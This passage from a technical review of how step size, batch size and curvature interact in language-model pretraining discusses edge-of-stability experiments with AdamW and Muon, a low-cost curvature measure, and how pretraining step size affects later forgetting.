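(2/η) × (1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁)

which is 38/η for the common value β₁ = 0.9. The ordinary sharpness can keep rising, because P can grow with it. Weight decay replaces 2/η with 2/η − γ, as Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature*, show. With η = 0.004 and γ = 0.1, that changes the first factor only from 500 to 499.9.

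### Text seen only once

When a model sees each passage once, every batch is a fresh sample from the same source as the test text, so the average gradient is the gradient of the expected loss on new text. Memorising past passages does little to lower the loss on the next batch, and overfitting, the main concern in the experiments on small datasets, matters much less.

Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Implicit Bias*, tested whether minibatch noise still helps in this setting. They trained the language model GPT-2-small on web text, and two image classifiers, one on photographs and one on a synthetic version of CIFAR-10 with 5 million images. Small batches eventually gave a lower test loss when the runs reused a limited dataset, but large batches did better after any given number of steps when the data were fresh. Raising the batch size partway through a single-pass run made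 the loss drop sharply and then follow a time-shifted version of the curve from a run that used large batches from the start.

Vyas and colleagues conclude that noisy runs stay near a "golden path", the path of noiseless gradient descent. That path still has finite steps, so their experiments separate the effect of noise from that of step length but do not compare either with gradient flow. Weight decay still improved the loss on standard tasks in single-pass training, so regularisation can help there too.

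An implicit bias can affect what a model does later even when its training and test losses are close. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) argues that in language modelling the bias matters mainly because it selects networks that adapt more easily to other tasks.

### Testing stability with a local quadratic model

The most extensive measurements are in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* by Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026). They trained models with 43, 104, 344 and 787 million parameters using AdamW, mostly on the web-text dataset FineWeb, and examined over 3,000 checkpoints from more than 100 runs. In most runs the step size rose during the first 4 per cent of steps, then stayed constant, and fell during the last 20 per cent.

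Variation in the Hessian between batches also affects stability here, as at the stochastic edge of stability, so checking whether the sharpness equals a threshold is not enough. Cai and colleagues therefore simulated training from each checkpoint. They replaced every batch's loss with its quadratic approximation, froze Adam's scaling P, and ran the optimiser on these quadratics. If the simulation diverged while the real run continued normally, the quadratic approximation had failed.

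It failed in two ways. The first is negative curvature, which magnifies displacements in the quadratic model at every step size, as in the error bounds for gradient flow. Cai and colleagues use "edge of convexity" for the state where the lowest eigenvalue of the rescaled Hessian is negative but at most a tenth the size of the largest.

Estimating the lowest eigenvalue from a single batch gives a value that is too negative, because each batch has its own random directions of negative curvature. At one checkpoint, the lowest eigenvectors from ten batches were nearly orthogonal, whereas the top eigenvectors were similar across batches. Cai and colleagues avoided this bias by drawing a fresh batch at every step of the eigenvalue calculation.

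To isolate the second failure, which does depend on the step size, they added a quadratic penalty that raises every eigenvalue by the size of the most negative one. They then ran the simulation for 25 to 50 steps at several multiples of the training step size, using the same sequence of batches each time. In their illustrative run, the simulation was stable at 0.8 and 1.0 times the training step size but diverged at 1.2 times. The training step size was therefore close to the largest at which the quadratic model is stable. They counted a checkpoint as at the edge of stability if the smallest multiple at which the simulation diverged was between 0.9 and 1.1.

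The penalty makes the limit look lower than it is. If the most negative eigenvalue is 9 per cent of the size of the largest, the penalty raises the largest by 9 per cent and lowers the estimated limit by about as much, which is nearly the whole tolerance. The individual classifications are therefore less certain than the broad pattern. The team also removed 6 per cent of the test sequences, mostly because they contained rare tokens. Adam's v is tiny for the weights of such tokens, so those weights could have dominated the rescaled curvature.

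### Where the edge appeared and disappeared

For the three larger models, 54 of the 90 checkpoints at the three smallest peak step sizes (about 0.0003 to 0.00125) were at the edge of stability. At peak step sizes of 0.01 and above, only 12 of 90 were, because most of these runs had gone past the limit. At 38 checkpoints, the simulation diverged at every multiple tested.

Step sizes above the estimated limit did not always harm training. The 787-million-parameter model trained best with a peak step size of 0.0025, and in runs with that peak or a higher one, the step size exceeded the limit at 44 of 50 checkpoints. Much larger steps raised the final loss. At a peak of 0.04, the limit averaged about a tenth of the step size.

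Small batches could keep training away from the edge. The 43-million-parameter model stayed near it for most of training with batches of 512 or 1,024 sequences. With batches of 256, none of the tested multiples made the simulation diverge after step 3,600. Across five datasets, the batch size at which the edge appeared had a correlation of 0.95 with the largest batch size that kept the final loss within 0.3 per cent of the best. The edge appeared below that largest size on two datasets and above it on three, so a run with a well-chosen batch size may be on either side of the edge.

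Abruptly cutting the step size also moved training away from the edge. The next table shows six such runs of the 43-million-parameter model, all of which had been at the edge for most of the checkpoints before the cut.

| Peak step size | Step size after the cut, as a share of the peak | Checkpoints at the edge after the cut |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 60% | None |
| 0.002 | 45% | None |
| 0.002 | 30% | None |
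| 0.008 | 70% | 26 of 36 |
| 0.004 | 70% | 7 of 36 |
| 0.0005 | 70% | None |

The limit kept falling after the cut. When the step size dropped to 60 per cent of its peak, the smallest multiple of it that diverged was typically 1.3, or 78 per cent of the peak. If the run was exactly at its limit before the cut, the limit had since fallen by about a fifth. Cohen and colleagues saw the sharpness rise to its new threshold after a similar cut in full-batch training, but here it often did not reach the threshold before the run ended.

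Negative curvature was much more persistent. Cai and colleagues report the edge of convexity throughout pretraining, and 79 of the 90 checkpoints at the three smallest peak step sizes met the full definition. Negative curvature weakened as the step size decayed, but it did not disappear. In one set of runs, the most negative eigenvalue was about −850 while the step size was constant and between −56 and −540 once the step size had fallen below half its peak.

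### Can a flow describe any phase of pretraining?

During the constant phase, a flow that ignores the step size is a poor model of any run at or beyond its stability limit. It is not clearly a better model during warm-up. Kalra and colleagues trained GPT-style transformers with three peak step sizes and found that the preconditioned sharpness fell as the step size rose, stayed near the threshold during the constant phase, and rose again during decay. This suggests that the growing step size was already forcing the curvature down during warm-up.

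Gradient flow is most likely to approximate pretraining during learning-rate decay, but only if the flow starts from the weights at the beginning of that phase. By then the run has spent most of its steps at the edge of stability, so a flow from the initial weights would probably be somewhere else. The flow would also have to include Adam's rescaling. Noise also separates small-batch runs from any deterministic path, even if they never reach the edge of stability.

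Negative curvature makes it hard to guarantee that a flow stays close to AdamW for even a short time. With an eigenvalue of −850, a step size of 0.004 and β₁ = 0.9, the quadratic model multiplies a displacement by about 1.7 per step, which is a factor of several hundred thousand over 25 steps. Smaller steps reduce the growth per step but not the growth over the same elapsed time. The real runs did not diverge, so the quadratic model greatly overstates the growth. A worst-case bound based on this curvature would be useless, but the actual distance between AdamW and a suitable flow could still be small, and finding out would require computing both paths.

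### Measuring curvature with a few forward passes

Measuring curvature in large models takes a lot of computation. Cai and colleagues estimate that each Hessian-vector product takes about as much computation as three gradients, and finding an eigenvalue can take hundreds of these products. Kalra and colleagues instead search along the optimiser's next update direction for the smallest step size that would raise the loss, and define the critical sharpness as 2 divided by that step size. The search doubles or halves a guess and then narrows the interval. It usually takes five or six evaluations of the loss and needs no second derivatives.

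For gradient descent on a quadratic, critical sharpness is an average of the Hessian's eigenvalues, weighted by the squared components of the gradient, so it can be well below the ordinary sharpness. For example, if the eigenvalues are 20 and 1 and the gradient's components in those directions are 1 and 3, the critical sharpness is (1 × 20 + 9 × 1)/10 = 2.9, and a single step with a step size of up to 0.69 does not raise the loss. Repeated steps with a step size above 0.1 still diverge, because each one enlarges the coordinate with eigenvalue 20. A run can therefore be unstable even when its critical sharpness is low enough that the next step does not raise the loss.

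In small networks trained on full batches, the critical sharpness stayed almost flat early in training while the ordinary sharpness rose, and then the critical sharpness jumped to the threshold. In the transformers, the critical sharpness followed the preconditioned sharpness closely but stayed below the threshold during the constant phase.

Kalra and colleagues then measured the curvature in published checkpoints of OLMo-2, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. It fell quickly at first, then rose through the rest of pretraining on 4 trillion tokens and through a later stage on more specialised text. The step size was falling for almost all of this time, which raised the stability threshold, so the rise in curvature fits the pattern in smaller models. The measurements do not show how close the model was to the threshold, or whether the curvature would have risen as much under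 gradient flow.

The low-compute measurement does not cover every way in which an optimiser can approach instability. In *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied Muon, an increasingly popular optimiser that replaces each layer's gradient matrix with an approximately orthogonal one. Using a version without momentum on models of 22 million to 1 billion parameters, they found that a suitably defined sharpness still levelled off near 2/η. But the average step stopped lowering the loss before that point, and successive updates did not come close to reversing direction as they would in a simple oscillation. These signs of the edge of stability coincide for gradient descent on a one-parameter quadratic, but they did not coincide for Muon.

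Chen and colleagues also raised the step size partway through training in the two smaller models. The loss rose at first, but validation loss was lower by the end of the schedule. In single-pass training, training loss and validation loss are nearly the same, so this is better evidence that larger steps speed up training than that they improve generalisation.

### Larger steps and later forgetting

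Developers usually fine-tune a pretrained model on a narrower dataset, which can make it forget some of what it learned earlier. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested whether the pretraining step size affects this forgetting. They pretrained a 60-million-parameter model on 192 billion tokens with peak step sizes from 0.0001 to 0.003, fine-tuned each version on code, and measured its loss on the original kind of text.

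Watts and colleagues got the best pretrained model with a peak learning rate of 0.0003. Raising the peak made the pretrained model worse, but forgetting at the same fine-tuning loss kept falling up to a peak of 0.003. The 0.003 peak also gave the smallest loss increase when they compressed the weights to 4 bits each. Similarly, decaying the learning rate over the last 20 per cent of training gave the best pretrained model, while decaying it over the last 5 per cent, the shortest period they tried, gave the least forgetting.

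A second-order approximation suggests why. If fine-tuning moves the weights by Δ, and the gradient of the pretraining loss is small, that loss rises by about

½‖Δ‖²κ

where κ is the curvature of the pretraining loss in the direction of Δ. Watts and colleagues found that κ fell steadily as the peak step size rose. The formula usually overestimated the forgetting, however, especially after long pretraining, so curvature explains the direction of the effect better than its size.

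The largest reported reductions came from sharpness-aware minimisation rather than larger steps. In the 60-million-parameter model, it cut the rise in pretraining loss after fine-tuning on code from 0.5 to 0.1, or 80 per cent. Used only late in the training of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, it reduced the loss of benchmark performance by 31 per cent after fine-tuning on mathematics and by 40 per cent after 4-bit compression. On a music dataset, it did not reduce forgetting at that scale.

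The best step size also depends on which abilities matter later. Kalra and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 on mixtures of mathematics and its original training text. Large steps on mostly mathematical data gave the best scores on school mathematics problems but lowered scores on a broad test of knowledge. The best compromise was about 60 per cent original text and a step size of 0.00003.

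### The missing comparison with a flow

These experiments compare AdamW runs with one another, so they show that step size changes curvature and forgetting, but not how a computed flow would have performed. Closer tests of continuous models of Adam have used only small networks. For example, *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* measures the distance between the solution to its equations and Adam's path in a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer.

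In single-pass training, a run with a step size 50 times smaller and the same batch size needs 50 times as much text to cover the same elapsed time. Reusing the text brings back overfitting. Shrinking the batches by the same factor removes the need for more text, but under SGD it leaves η/B, and so the noise, unchanged. If a small-step run on the usual amount of text predicts new text worse, the reason may be that it covered less of its path, not that it was heading for a worse solution.
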